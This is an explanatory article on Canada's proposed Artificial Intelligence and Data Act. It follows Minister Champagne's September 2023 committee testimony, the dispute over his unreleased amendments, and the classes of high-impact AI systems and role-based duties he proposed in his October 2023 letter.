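# Minister Champagne's September 2023 testimony and October 2023 letter on amending Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

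## The bill and the committee before the hearing

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a proposed Canadian law on how private businesses design, develop and use artificial intelligence. It was part of Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, which François-Philippe Champagne, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, introduced in the House of Commons on 16 June 2022. On 26 September 2023, Champagne appeared as the first witness in a Commons committee's study of the bill and promised amendments without supplying their wording. A dispute followed, both because AIDA left a great deal unspecified and because committees customarily hear witnesses before amending a bill.

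Bill C-27 proposed three new statutes. Part 1 was the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA), which would replace the privacy rules in a federal statute of 2000. Part 2 would create a tribunal to hear appeals from the Privacy Commissioner's decisions and impose penalties under the CPPA. Part 3 was AIDA, which had no predecessor in an earlier bill. A short fourth part dealt only with coming into force. Charland, Savoie and van den Berg (2022), in *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, the Library of Parliament's guide to the text, trace the two privacy parts to Bill C-11 of November 2020, which died when Parliament dissolved in August 2021. The Privacy Commissioner's office had sent Parliament a submission on Bill C-11.

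The House debated C-27 at second reading, the stage at which members accept or reject a bill in principle, on six days over nearly six months, ending on 24 April 2023. According to the official record, the Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session*, members voted twice that day, 205 to 109 and 203 to 112, and sent the bill to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (the industry committee). There were two votes because the New Democratic Party (NDP) had split off the AI part for a separate vote. According to openparliament.ca's summary of the debate, *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022*, the Conservatives called for the AI part to be completely rewritten and put in its own bill. The committee still received all three statutes together.

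### AIDA as tabled

AIDA applied to businesses working with AI systems in the course of international or interprovincial trade. It did not cover federal government institutions, or products and services under the control of the defence minister or the heads of Canada's two main intelligence agencies. Section 2 defined an AI system broadly, as a technological system that works "autonomously or partly autonomously" on data about human activities, using machine learning, a neural network, a genetic algorithm "or another technique" to generate content or make decisions, recommendations or predictions (quoted in Thomasen, 2023).

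Most of the duties depended on a narrower term, the "high-impact system". Section 7 required anyone who designed an AI system, developed it or made it available for use to assess whether it was high-impact. If it was, sections 8 and 9 required them to set up measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output, and to monitor whether the measures were followed and effective. Under section 12, they also had to tell the minister as soon as feasible if use of the system caused or was likely to cause "material harm". Those who supplied or operated a high-impact system also had to publish a plain-language description of its use, outputs and safeguards (section 11).

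The bill defined some of these words. "Harm" covered an individual's physical or mental injury, property damage and financial loss. "Biased output" meant a result that, without justification, treated someone adversely on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as sex or race. The bill did not define "material harm", and it defined a "high-impact system" only as one that "meets the criteria for a high-impact system that are established in regulations". In a House speech posted on openparliament.ca, one MP read out those words, asked "When will we know what the bill means?" and called this kind of drafting tautology.

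Regulations are rules that the cabinet, or sometimes a single minister, makes under an Act once Parliament has passed it. Members of Parliament do not debate them clause by clause as they do a bill. Sookman (2023), a lawyer who analysed AIDA that January, concluded that "all of the obligations" on AI systems were left to future regulations. That slightly overstates the point, since the bill did show what kinds of duty it imposed. But it did not show who would bear the main ones, and the duties repeatedly used the phrase "in accordance with the regulations", so even a firm that knew they applied to it could not have known what would satisfy them.

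One argument for drafting the bill this way was that a cabinet can revise a regulation far faster than Parliament can amend a statute, which matters for a technology that changes as quickly as AI. The bill's preamble referred to the need for "an agile regulatory framework". By April 2023 the government had also published a companion paper on how it expected to use the power. DLA Piper's *Canada releases companion paper on Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023) lists some of the factors the government would weigh, including the risk to health and safety, the possible effect on human rights, the severity of the potential harm and the scale of use. The companion paper set no thresholds for these factors and had no legal force.

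The bill made the minister responsible for enforcement. He could demand a company's records, order an audit at the company's expense, and order the company to stop using a high-impact system that he had reasonable grounds to believe posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Section 33 allowed but did not require him to designate a senior official as Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner, and to delegate to that official any of his powers under the regulatory part of the Act except the power to make regulations. The commissioner would have had only the powers the minister chose to delegate. The CPPA, by contrast, would have given the Privacy Commissioner order-making powers directly.

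The penalties came in two tiers. As Charland and colleagues set them out, a company that breached the duties in sections 6 to 12 faced a fine of up to $10 million or 3% of its gross global revenue, whichever was greater, on conviction by indictment, the more serious form of prosecution. The heavier tier went up to $25 million or 5% of global revenue, and for individuals up to five years less a day in prison. It covered three offences:

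- possessing or using personal information to build or run an AI system, knowing or believing that someone had obtained it through a crime;
- making a system available while knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm, or being reckless about this, where the harm then occurred;
- making a system available with intent to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss, where the loss then occurred.

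None of AIDA's three criminal offences depended on whether a system was high-impact. The bill's harshest provisions were therefore among its clearer ones, although it did not define "serious harm" either. The everyday duties, which far more companies would have had to meet, were less clear.

### A firm reads the bill

The managers of a small company that sells hiring software in several provinces might read the 2022 text to find out whether the Act would cover them. Their program compares applicants' résumés with those of past hires and gives the employer a ranked list.

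The managers can answer the first questions under the bill. The software uses machine learning to make recommendations from data about people, so it is an AI system. The company designed the software and sells it across provincial borders, so it is carrying on a regulated activity and is responsible for the system. Section 7 then requires the managers to assess whether the software is high-impact using the criteria in the regulations, which they can't do because there are no regulations.

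They could not tell from the Act's purpose whether the system was high-impact, because the cabinet had yet to write the test. A ranking that pushed women down the list could be biased output, and a rejected applicant could suffer economic loss, which counts as harm. Section 8 addresses these risks, but the possibility of harm does not make a system high-impact. The meaning of bias was also partly open. Philippe Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner, pointed out in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2023) that the government could also decide by regulation what justified an otherwise discriminatory decision.

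The companion paper also does not settle whether the software is high-impact. Its possible effects on human rights suggest that it is, but the scale of use may suggest otherwise if the firm has forty small customers. The managers have no guidance on how to weigh one factor against the other.

The company's duties under AIDA would depend on whether its software was high-impact. If it was not, the company would have to do little more than record its reasons for thinking so and, if it used anonymized data, follow some rules on that data. If it was, the company would need a system of risk controls, monitoring, publication and notification, and could be fined for failing to comply. For a small firm, the maximum fine would be $10 million, because the alternative limit of 3% of revenue is higher only when revenue exceeds about $333 million a year. The company could defend itself in court by proving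 due diligence, but it would first have to know what diligence required. It would not have faced prosecution as soon as the bill passed, because AIDA was to come into force on dates set by the cabinet. But in the meantime it could not plan, or tell a parliamentary committee whether the law would suit its business.

Lawyers at Dentons wrote that organizations "have been left struggling to understand whether they will be affected" by the bill. Hemmadi (2023) reported in *Champagne pledges to spell out types of AI applications* that the government planned to develop the regulations over the two years after passage, and that businesses and digital rights advocates both found the draft too vague. The minister's October 2023 letter later proposed naming specific uses of AI, including employment decisions.

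### The joint letter of 25 September 2023

Although some wanted the bill held back, in April 2023, a few days before the second-reading vote, the heads of several technology startups and a group of prominent researchers called on Parliament to move ahead with AIDA. Hemmadi (2023), in *Startup executives and researchers sign letter backing Ottawa's proposed AI law*, quotes them as saying, "The pace at which AI is developing now requires timely action". On this view, an incomplete statute that regulators could fill in later was better than several more years without one.

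The opposite case reached Champagne the day before he testified, in OpenMedia's *Joint letter of concern regarding the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* (2023), which 19 organizations and 26 individuals signed. The organizations were mostly civil liberties and digital rights groups, including the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, OpenMedia itself and the English- and French-speaking sections of Amnesty International in Canada. Most of the individuals were academics, among them Thomasen and the law professors Teresa Scassa and Michael Geist of the University of Ottawa. No AI company signed. The signatories sent copies to the industry committee's chair, vice-chairs and members, so the committee had the argument before the hearing.

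They mainly asked the government to take AIDA out of Bill C-27. They called the bill "not adequate for committee consideration" and said the committee needed its time for the privacy parts, which many of them had separate complaints about. They denied that this would cause delay, because the department was aiming to have AI rules in force in 2025 and they thought a better bill could still meet that date. That was optimistic, since a new bill would have had to start again at first reading, and C-27 had taken ten months to get from there to committee.

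If the government refused, the signatories wanted it to address five concerns. One was that the bill did not define a high-impact system. They answered the claim that regulations made the law agile by saying that leaving so much to regulations was "diminishing democratic accountability". They also doubted that the law should be based on the high-impact category at all, because many "lower impact" systems could do serious damage in combination and still escape it. Champagne's department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, had a mandate to build up the AI industry, and the signatories thought it improper for the same department to police that industry through a commissioner placed under it. They also asked for recognition of privacy as a fundamental human right, proper public consultation, and rules that covered government, including the security agencies.

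Amendments could resolve some of these complaints more fully than others. A committee could quickly add a definition to the bill, but moving the regulator out of the department would have meant rebuilding much of the Act, and no amendment could supply a consultation that never took place. The signatories wrote that amendments, "including that definition, may be pending", so word of possible changes was circulating outside Parliament before the minister spoke.

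Three days after the letter came out, the Conservative member Bernard Généreux told the committee about an open letter in the Montreal newspaper *La Presse*. He said that 45 experts in AI and privacy had signed it three days earlier, and that they wanted the bill split in two because the committee would never have time to study both subjects. This is almost certainly the same letter, since the date, the request and the reason all match, and its 19 organizations and 26 other signatories total 45. *Canadians deserve to be protected from AI overreach* (2023), a press release from the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG), one of the signatories, gives the same total, and the BCCLA's *Lettre collective exprimant des réserves concernant la Loi sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2023) is a French version with the same names. Généreux described all 45 as experts, though 19 were organizations.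 He also supposed that they were among the 300 experts and organizations the minister had met, which is hard to reconcile with the letter's complaint that there had been no public consultation.

### How a committee changes a bill

A House of Commons committee normally studies a bill in two stages. It first hears witnesses, who may include the minister, officials, companies, academics and advocacy groups, many of whom also send written briefs. In the second stage, clause-by-clause consideration, members go through the text in order, propose amendments and vote on each clause. The hearings come first because members are supposed to learn from witnesses what needs changing. The amended bill then goes back to the full House, and after that to the Senate.

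Only members of the committee can move amendments there. Francis Drouin, a Liberal, insisted on this at the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's meeting of 28 September 2023: "A minister never presents an amendment to a committee." A minister who wants a change therefore needs a committee member, in practice one from the governing party, to move it at the clause-by-clause stage, for which the committee had not yet set a date. This rule governs who moves an amendment and when the committee votes on it, but it does not stop a minister from showing members a draft months earlier.

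Champagne's Liberals had a minority government, and they also lacked a majority on the twelve-member committee. The chair, the Liberal Joël Lightbound, could vote only to break a tie. The other eleven members were five Liberals, four Conservatives, one member of the Bloc Québécois and Brian Masse of the NDP. The opposition parties could defeat the government by six votes to five if they voted together, but the government won by the same margin if either the Bloc or the NDP sided with it. Both happened within the first two meetings on the bill. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2023) for 26 September record that Masse voted with the five Liberals to shut down a Conservative motion about cell phone prices. Two days later, the government lost by six votes to five when a Liberal moved to cut off debate on the minister's missing amendments.

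## The testimony of 26 September and the order to produce the amendments

Champagne began his appearance on 26 September 2023 with the "good news" that he had listened to the criticism of Bill C-27 and that the government would amend it. According to the transcript, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 086* (2023), he said that his office and department had held more than 300 meetings about the bill with academics, businesses and civil society groups. He then read out eight amendments, three to the privacy part and five to AIDA.

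The privacy amendments would recognize a fundamental right to privacy, strengthen the protection of children's privacy, and let the Privacy Commissioner settle more cases by agreement with companies, without going to the tribunal or the courts. Champagne gave the AI amendments in this order:

1. The Act would define classes of system that would typically count as high-impact, such as systems that make important decisions about loans or employment.
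2. General-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT would carry distinct duties of their own.
3. The Act would separate the roles along the AI "value chain" more clearly, so that a company that develops a system and a company that manages or deploys one would each know its duties.
4. The AI and Data Commissioner would have a stronger and clearer role, and could share information and co-operate with other regulators.
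5. Key definitions and requirements would match more closely the European Union's AI Act and the rules of other advanced economies in the OECD, so that Canadian companies could sell abroad more easily.

The first promise indicated that the government had hiring software in mind, but whether a program that only ranks applicants "makes" a decision when the employer has the final say depends on the legal text.

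Bernard Généreux took the 300 to be people and organizations, in a country of 40 million, and told Champagne that the government had consulted none of the people Généreux had spoken to. Champagne replied that he consulted widely, and named the Montreal AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. He did not break down the figure, so one cannot tell from it how many of the meetings concerned AI or how many were with companies.

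### A framework instead of prescriptive rules

Champagne promised to add some detail to AIDA but defended its broad drafting, saying he had made the bill flexible on purpose. He argued that a prescriptive law, which lists exact requirements, may be obsolete within five years, while a framework sets out broad principles and leaves the detail to regulations and codes that a government can change as the technology changes. He said Parliament gets a chance to update such laws "probably only once every decade", so he wanted one that would last.

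His main example was the existing federal privacy statute, which he called "still relevant 20 years after it was passed", although it was older than Facebook and Twitter. But earlier in the same hour, he had called the privacy framework "completely outdated" to explain why Parliament needed to act. Sébastien Lemire of the Bloc Québécois took up the example two days later. He pointed to the power Facebook had gained in those years and said the law's long life had caused major setbacks.

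Champagne also cited ChatGPT, which nobody on the committee had heard of when he tabled the bill. The example only partly supports the case for a flexible law, because AIDA was already flexible and within 16 months the minister thought it needed an amendment to deal with general-purpose systems. He compared AI with human cloning as well, where humanity had drawn a line and kept to it. But a flat ban on one practice is about as prescriptive as a rule can be, so the comparison supports having limits more than it supports leaving them open. When Lemire asked whether the bill required Parliament to review it after some years, Champagne said that to his knowledge it did not, because the framework could evolve without one.

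### "Amendments" or "ideas"

Rick Perkins, a Conservative, questioned the minister first and asked him to table the amendments that day so that the committee could discuss them with the upcoming witnesses. Champagne said he was "not the master of procedure" and left the matter to the chair.

A few minutes later Brian Masse of the NDP interrupted a Liberal member's questions on a point of order. He had heard both the minister and his colleagues speak of amendments, and asked whether "drafted legal amendments" existed, "or are we at ideas right now?" Champagne answered that the legal text would come at clause-by-clause, which he understood to be the normal practice. He said he was giving members "the direction" early to help them, because they might otherwise have spent half an hour arguing for a right to privacy that the government already meant to add.

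Masse was not satisfied. The committee planned about 13 meetings with four or five witnesses at each, and it had asked the witnesses to send in their proposed amendments beforehand. The witnesses would now have to respond to a speech that members did not have a copy of. Masse joked that he could put the minister's remarks into ChatGPT and have it write the amendments.

Champagne then partly conceded, offering his speaking notes, a letter to the chair "with more specificity", and the detailed wording "as quickly as possible". He gave no date for the wording, and IT World Canada's *Liberals to add ‘fundamental right to privacy’ to proposed law* reported that this frustrated several opposition members.

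Généreux more bluntly called it "completely inconceivable" that members would question the Privacy Commissioner two days later without the amendments. In the English transcript, he asks whether Champagne wrote them "on a paper napkin". But he was speaking French, and the original in the Comité permanent de l'industrie et de la technologie's *Témoignages, Numéro 086* (2023) reads "sur le coin de votre table" (on the corner of your table). He did mention a napkin on 28 September, in the French transcript published by the House of Commons (2023). With either phrase, he meant that if the minister had amendments, they were on paper somewhere and he should table them. Champagne had said only "We will certainly" when Généreux moved on to children's privacy.

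### The voluntary code of 27 September

The next morning, in Montréal, Champagne launched a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. The Government of Canada's news release, *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023), called the code a "critical bridge" to the day AIDA would come into force. The code took effect at once and had six principles: accountability, safety, fairness and equity, transparency, human oversight and monitoring, and validity and robustness.

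The full text of the code (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2023) assigns different measures to developers and managers. Developers check their training data for bias and test their systems for weaknesses before release, while managers watch for harmful uses afterwards. Developers of publicly available systems also agree to commission outside audits and provide a free way to detect content their systems generate. The code has no penalties. The department lists 46 signatories, including Cohere, IBM and Telus. OpenAI is not on the list, although the code's first example of an advanced system is ChatGPT.

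Champagne had not told the committee about the code, but when the Liberal Julie Dabrusin asked about protecting actors and writers from AI, he said that he had "an announcement coming" and had been advised not to say everything that day. A public consultation on the code had begun in early August, according to the OECD (2026), but members learned of the code's launch from the news. Masse complained that the minister had given a public event information he had withheld from "his own committee the day before". Lemire said a voluntary code was the opposite of the highest industry standards.

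Champagne's silence about the code hurt the study less than the missing amendments did, because the code did not change the bill and the committee had no vote on it. But the silence made it harder to believe that he had come to tell members as much as he could. The code also overlapped with his second and third promises, since it dealt with general-purpose systems and separated developers from managers. The department had evidently worked out in some detail what it wanted from such companies, though the amendments may still not have been ready, since a voluntary code does not have to fit into a statute.

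### The meeting of 28 September

The committee had set aside 28 September for Philippe Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner, who had sent it 15 recommendations. In his opening remarks, he welcomed the minister's promises on the right to privacy and on compliance agreements, but said it would be "important to see the details". The first questioner, the Conservative Brad Vis, apologized to him and moved a production order calling on Champagne and his department to hand over the amendments, and any related briefing notes and memos, within five business days.

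The Liberals tried to adjourn the debate and lost. Perkins then proposed that the committee also pause its study until the minister produced the amendments. Masse and the four Conservatives voted for the pause, but Lemire and the five Liberals defeated it. Lemire wanted the documents but thought the committee had a responsibility to keep hearing witnesses.

The pause almost passed by accident when the Liberal Sonia Sidhu said "yes" as the clerk called her name, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 087* (2023). She explained that she had only answered to her name, but the chair ruled that it counted as a vote in favour. Members then agreed unanimously to let her change it. The Conservatives agreed even though the pause they wanted would have carried by six votes to five had her "yes" stood.

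Ryan Turnbull, Champagne's parliamentary secretary, proposed a compromise under which the minister would produce the amendments "when they are available" and return to discuss them, and the order would no longer cover briefing notes and memos. Perkins objected that without a date the text might not arrive until clause-by-clause review, and moved to restore the deadline of five business days. According to the minutes of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, his motion passed by six votes to five. The committee accepted Turnbull's other changes by ten to none, then adopted the whole order by six to five, with only the Liberals against.

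The order therefore required "the amendments discussed by the Minister", although Turnbull had offered only "a letter and some information" by the following week. It left out the papers most likely to show how far the drafting had got. Perkins did not press for them, saying he was mainly interested in the amendments.

By then Dufresne had left. Lightbound had released him just after five o'clock, before any member had asked him a question. Tech Newsday's *Champagne squeezed to produce proposed amendments on privacy, AI bills* (2023) noted that he had waited for more than an hour. Turnbull had called the debate "a colossal waste of the committee's time" while a witness sat there, and Perkins had answered, "You guys started the fire."

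### The objection and the replies

The opposition argued that witnesses prepare their evidence on the legal text of a bill, but the minister had announced changes to that text without showing what they were. Witnesses might therefore spend their time on provisions that were about to be removed, and they would have no chance to comment on the new ones, because the hearings end before clause-by-clause review begins.

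Masse added that non-profit groups and companies spend money on drafting their proposals and risk their reputations when they present them in public. He also said that a description of an amendment does not reveal its technical faults. He recalled that Liberals had ruled the government's own amendments to one of his bills out of order, and that the committee had stopped several times during its work on another bill, C-34, because nobody quite understood what the amendments would do. One example of this problem was the right to privacy, which Champagne said would go in the body of the Act, although he could not tell the Conservative Ryan Williams in which provision. Perkins argued that the wording and placement of the right would decide whether it had "teeth".

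Turnbull mainly replied that the minister had only shown he was open to changes, and that the hearings would help refine them. Francis Drouin, another Liberal, made the similar point that committees normally hear evidence before writing amendments. This is the stronger part of the government's defence, because a minister who arrived with finished text might well have seemed to have made up his mind before hearing anyone.

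Turnbull's defence assumed that the government had not yet made its decisions, which does not fit what Champagne had said. Champagne had told members that the government "will propose" these changes, and that witnesses "should listen to me" so as not to testify on "things we are already fixing". His advice assumed that the decisions had been made, in which case witnesses needed to see them. If they had not been made, witnesses had no reason to drop those subjects.

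Drouin also cited the rule that only committee members can move amendments. Masse answered that the department writes a minister's amendments and another member moves them "in name only".

Turnbull then asked whether Perkins would submit his own amendments on the same timetable. The comparison is only partly fair, because the opposition parties had not announced eight specific changes and had no department to draft them. The government also needed just one opposition party's support to pass its amendments, so witnesses had much more reason to plan around the government's changes.

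The opposition overstated the damage, though. Much of the bill was outside the eight promises, including the tribunal and the rule that let companies use personal data without consent for a "legitimate interest", and evidence on those parts would still be useful. The committee had also scheduled the privacy parts first, so the AIDA wording could have arrived some weeks later and still reached the AI witnesses in time. Some witnesses also gained from the early notice. Daniel Konikoff of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association told *The Hill Times*, in *‘The devil’s in the details, and we don’t have any’*, that his group was "pretty thrilled" about the right to privacy, but that late amendments that might not even be written had "thrown a wrench" into the process.

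### Whether drafts existed

The best evidence that Champagne had something in writing is his reply to Lemire late in the hearing of 26 September. In the English transcript, he accepts that members need to see his speech, along with a draft version of "the amendments that we will be presenting and that I already have". The French original is "une ébauche des amendements que nous allons vous présenter et que j'ai déjà". *Ébauche* can mean a first draft, a sketch or an outline, and in his next sentence Champagne contrasted it with "le texte officiel". The French is also ambiguous about whether he already had the *ébauche* or the amendments themselves. He may have meant only the outline he had promised Masse about 20 minutes earlier.

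He had also told Lemire that the bill specified which systems were high-impact. People had found it too vague, he said, and "we added those details". The bill as tabled did not specify those systems. In French he said "le document", not "the bill", so he may have meant a draft or the companion paper, or he may have been speaking of a plan as if it were done.

However, Champagne told Masse, in English, that he had been asking officials "how quickly we can draft these amendments", which suggests that the text was not finished. On 28 September, Turnbull denied that a finished text existed: "They're not cooked up in the backroom." He added that he had no information the opposition lacked, and later that the minister had never said "I have amendments". Lemire then read the committee the reply the minister had given him and called it "crystal clear". Perkins said that Champagne had mentioned in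 conversations around the table that the amendments existed, but acknowledged that this was not in the testimony. He also treated the words "when they are available" in Turnbull's motion as an admission, but they were not one, because they could also refer to amendments that had not yet been written.

Most of these remarks are consistent with each other if Champagne had notes or an outline but no finished legal text. Turnbull denied only that the amendments were "already done, ready and waiting", which does not rule out a rough version. The members did not regard the matter as settled. A motion of 17 October, in the House of Commons' *INDU Committee Meeting*, still sought the texts of "any amendments" drafted for government members.

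According to The Hill Times, the minister's office first said it aimed to publish the amendments within days, which suggests that someone there thought the text was nearly ready. Late on 29 September, the day after the committee's order, the office said the full text would have to wait until the end of the study and that members would get a letter outlining the changes. When the newspaper asked why the text had not been ready before the hearings began, the minister's press secretary did not directly answer.

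## The letter of 3 October 2023

On 29 September, Champagne's office had promised a letter in place of the full text, and he addressed it to Joël Lightbound, the committee's chair. Champagne's press secretary, Audrey Champoux, told The Hill Times that the government wanted to hear the witnesses' opinions, and that committee members had themselves meant to propose some of the changes. In a follow-up letter from his department, ISED (2023), Champagne gave the first letter's date as 3 October. Walsh (2023), of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates it to 4 October, and the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2023) dates it to 5 October. Any of these dates would meet the committee's deadline of five business days, but Champagne did not send the amendments the committee had ordered.

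The French version, also from ISED (2023), is a four-page letter with an eight-page annex, most of it about AIDA. Champagne wrote that his officials were "currently working with the Department of Justice to draft these amendments". Government members would move the amendments once they were ready, and the committee's hearings could still influence them.

### The seven classes

Instead of leaving the meaning of "high-impact system" to regulations, Champagne now proposed to define it as any system with an intended use that could reasonably be placed in one of several listed classes. The list would go in a schedule, which is an attachment to an Act and part of the law. Geist (2023), in *Canada Plans to Regulate Search and Social Media Use of Artificial Intelligence*, reproduced the English wording of the classes, which cover the use of AI in:

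1. matters relating to "determinations in respect of employment", including recruitment, referral, hiring, pay, promotion, training, apprenticeship, transfer and termination;
2. deciding whether to provide services to an individual, what type, at what cost and in what order of priority;
3. processing biometric information, such as an image of a face, to identify people or to assess their behaviour or state of mind, except where they have consented to an identity check;
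4. moderating content on online platforms, including search engines and social media, or deciding which content to show most prominently;
5. health care and emergency services, except for the uses that make a product a medical device under the Food and Drugs Act, such as diagnosing or treating disease;
6. decisions by a court or administrative body about an individual who is a party to its proceedings;
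7. helping a peace officer to enforce the law.

These classes depend on what a system is for, regardless of how much harm it could do. A program that recommends training courses to staff would apparently be subject to the same duties as one that picks which of them to dismiss. The government's companion paper had listed the severity of harm and the scale of use among the factors to weigh, but neither is in the proposed definition. Sookman argued that AIDA could have included a threshold like the one in Canada's consumer product safety law, which covers only an "unreasonable hazard".

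The class on services is the widest. Sookman pointed out that the matching category in the EU's draft covered "essential" private services, while Champagne's covered services of any kind. Read literally, Champagne's class would cover a gym's use of AI to price each customer's membership.

The classes on courts and police are hard to fit into the bill because AIDA applied to private businesses. Sookman could not tell whether the government meant to extend the Act to public bodies. It may have meant to cover only the companies that sell AI systems to courts and police forces, but Champagne did not say.

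Champagne called the list "initial" and supported letting the Governor in Council, in practice the cabinet, change it as the technology and its effects changed. Parliament would therefore approve the first seven classes, and the cabinet could later add or remove classes without a vote in either House. He proposed no criteria for these changes. Geist wrote that the government planned to "drop the future regulatory process" for deciding which systems were high-impact, but this was true only of the initial list.

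If the committee accepted the list, the government would also propose removing section 7, which required companies to assess their systems against criteria in regulations. Companies would still have to determine whether they were covered, but would do so by checking their products against the schedule.

### Duties for each role

As tabled, sections 8 and 9 gave the same general duties to everyone responsible for a high-impact system, whether they had designed it or merely ran it. Champagne proposed to replace them with duties that depended on a company's role:

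- A company that develops a machine-learning model for high-impact use would set up controls on its data and measures against biased output before putting the model on the market. (The model is the trained component that a developer builds into a complete system.)
- The developer of a high-impact system would, before release, carry out an impact assessment, set up measures against harm and biased output, test the system, make sure it is reliable and robust, build in features for human oversight and write a manual for whoever will run it.
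- A company that makes the system available would pass on the manual.
- A company that manages the system's operations would take measures against biased output and test whether they work, keep humans overseeing the system, publish a description of it and its risks, and report serious incidents to the developer and the AI and Data Commissioner.

Anyone who substantially modified a high-impact or general-purpose system would become responsible for meeting the requirements that apply before release.

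The list is much more specific than the 2022 text, which required a company to "identify, assess and mitigate" risks as the regulations laid down. But the list of duties for every role except the model developer ends with following any other regulations the cabinet makes, and the model developer would also have to follow regulations. Champagne did not define a "serious incident" or a "substantial" modification, or explain whether reporting incidents to the commissioner would replace the section 12 duty to notify the minister of material harm.

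Anyone carrying on a regulated activity would also have to prepare an accountability framework, a set of internal documents covering staff roles and reporting lines, risk management, the handling of serious incidents, the data the system uses, staff training and anything else that regulations required. The commissioner could ask to see the framework, then give guidance or recommend corrections. Champagne did not limit this duty to high-impact systems, so a company whose software fell outside all seven classes might have had to write a framework too.

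One item in the framework is unclear about who must be told of serious incidents. Burns, Promislow and colleagues (2023), in *Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry of Canada Releases Proposed Amendments*, a note from the law firm Bennett Jones, took it to require procedures for advising an individual who is subject to a serious incident. In the French version, staff must "informer la personne des incidents graves" (inform the person of serious incidents). "La personne" here more naturally means the company, since a company is also a person in law. On the first reading, a rejected job applicant might learn that the software had failed, but on the second, only the company's management would.

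### General-purpose systems and AI-generated content

Champagne described general-purpose systems, such as ChatGPT, as those designed for many tasks in many contexts. He wrote that the law could treat them as high-impact systems, but that people the government consulted thought they were distinct enough to deserve their own rules.

Before releasing these systems, developers would carry out an impact assessment, take measures against biased output, test those measures and write a plain-language description of each system's capabilities, limitations and risks. Suppliers would give this description to users, and publish it if the system was open to the public. Operators would watch for uses that could lead to harm or biased output, act to reduce the risk, and report serious incidents to the developer and the commissioner.

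These duties are somewhat lighter than those for high-impact systems. Developers of general-purpose systems would not have to build in features for human oversight or guarantee robustness, and before release they would only have to take measures concerning bias. The boundary between the two categories is therefore important, but Champagne left it unclear. For example, an employer might use a general-purpose chatbot to sort résumés, and it could be unclear whether its developer "intended" that use.

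Champagne also proposed two rules to help people recognize AI-generated content. Where someone might reasonably mistake a system for a human, its operator would have to tell them it was an AI system. Developers of general-purpose systems that produce text or audiovisual material would have to try to ensure that the public could identify that material as AI-generated. The voluntary code already included something similar.

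### The commissioner and the definition of AI

The entry on the AI and Data Commissioner is the shortest of the five on AIDA. Champagne wanted to clarify the role, strengthen confidence that the commissioner could act independently, and have the office coordinate AI regulation so that regulators did not duplicate each other's work. The entry contains no new powers, but under other headings the commissioner would receive incident reports and could demand companies' accountability frameworks. Torkin Manes' *Legislative Update* (2023) summarized the entry as clarifying the commissioner's independence from the department. That goes further than Champagne did, since he did not offer to move the office out of the department or have it report to Parliament. Civil liberties groups had asked for a regulator at arm's length from the department.

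To align with other countries, Champagne offered one new definition, modelled on the OECD's. An AI system would be "a technological system that, using a model, makes inferences in order to generate output", such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This is broader than the 2022 definition, which covered only systems that process data about human activities and named particular techniques. The proposed definition was soon out of date. Sookman noted that the OECD had announced a change to its own definition, and that the EU would probably adopt the new one. Champagne named the EU's AI Act in the heading of this entry but did not identify any EU definition that he would copy.

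### The hiring-software firm reads the letter

The managers of the hiring-software company could now answer the question they could not answer in 2022. Their software would be high-impact, and it would no longer matter that the company had only forty customers. The class on employment includes both recruitment and hiring, and its words "in matters relating to determinations" are broad enough to cover a ranked list of applicants even if the employer makes the final choice.

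They could also start to plan. As the developer, the company would need an impact assessment, measures against bias, test results and a manual to give its customers. Each employer would probably be the operator. But if the company ran the software on its own servers and employers only read the rankings, the company might also be the operator, because Champagne did not explain what managing a system's operations meant.

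Champagne still did not indicate how large a gap between the rankings of men and women would count as biased output, how thorough an impact assessment had to be, or whether software already on the market would need one. He also did not mention penalties. Sookman raised another problem for this class of systems. Every province has its own employment standards law, and it was unclear how AIDA would work alongside them.

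The company could now have told the committee that the Act would cover it and said whether the planned duties were reasonable for a small business, but it could not have suggested changes to a clause it had not seen.

### Perkins compares the letter with the testimony

On 17 October, while moving another motion for the missing texts, Rick Perkins went through the eight promises one by one. The table sets out his comparison, using the letter and the transcript from the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology.

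| Subject | Testimony, 26 September | Letter, 3 October | Perkins's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to privacy | "we will propose an amendment" | Would amend the preamble and section 5 | No wording for section 5 |
| Children's privacy | "will put forward amendments" | Would amend the preamble and section 12 | No real change to section 12 |
| Compliance agreements | "more flexibility" for the Privacy Commissioner | Agreements could include a payment | Flexibility has disappeared |
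| High-impact systems | Will "define classes of systems" | Seven classes in a schedule | A schedule is not the Act |
| General-purpose AI | "specific and distinct obligations" | Separate duties for each role | Duties left to regulations |
| Value chain | "clearer differentiation" of roles | Separate duties for each role | No section named |
| AI and Data Commissioner | "we will strengthen and clarify the role" | "would support amendments to clarify" it | No longer a promise to act |
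| Alignment | "to align with the EU AI Act" | OECD definition; new sections 8 and 9 | General descriptions only |

Perkins was right that none of the eight entries contained full legal text, but several of his more specific charges were wrong. He told the committee that Champagne now considered section 12 "good enough" for children, but Champagne had proposed amending it to require organizations to consider minors' special interests. The heading of the entry on compliance agreements includes greater flexibility, although the only definite change under it is the payment. A schedule is part of an Act, and Champagne had written that he would amend the bill to create one. The duties for general-purpose systems would also be in the Act, with regulations adding detail.

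Champagne proposed replacing sections 8 and 9 under the heading on alignment, so Perkins was wrong to complain that he had not identified a section to amend on the value chain. Perkins's main worry was that an academic could go to prison for five years because a company later commercialized their research. Champagne did not propose changing the criminal offences, but each required knowledge, belief, recklessness or intent, so developing a system would not have been enough on its own.

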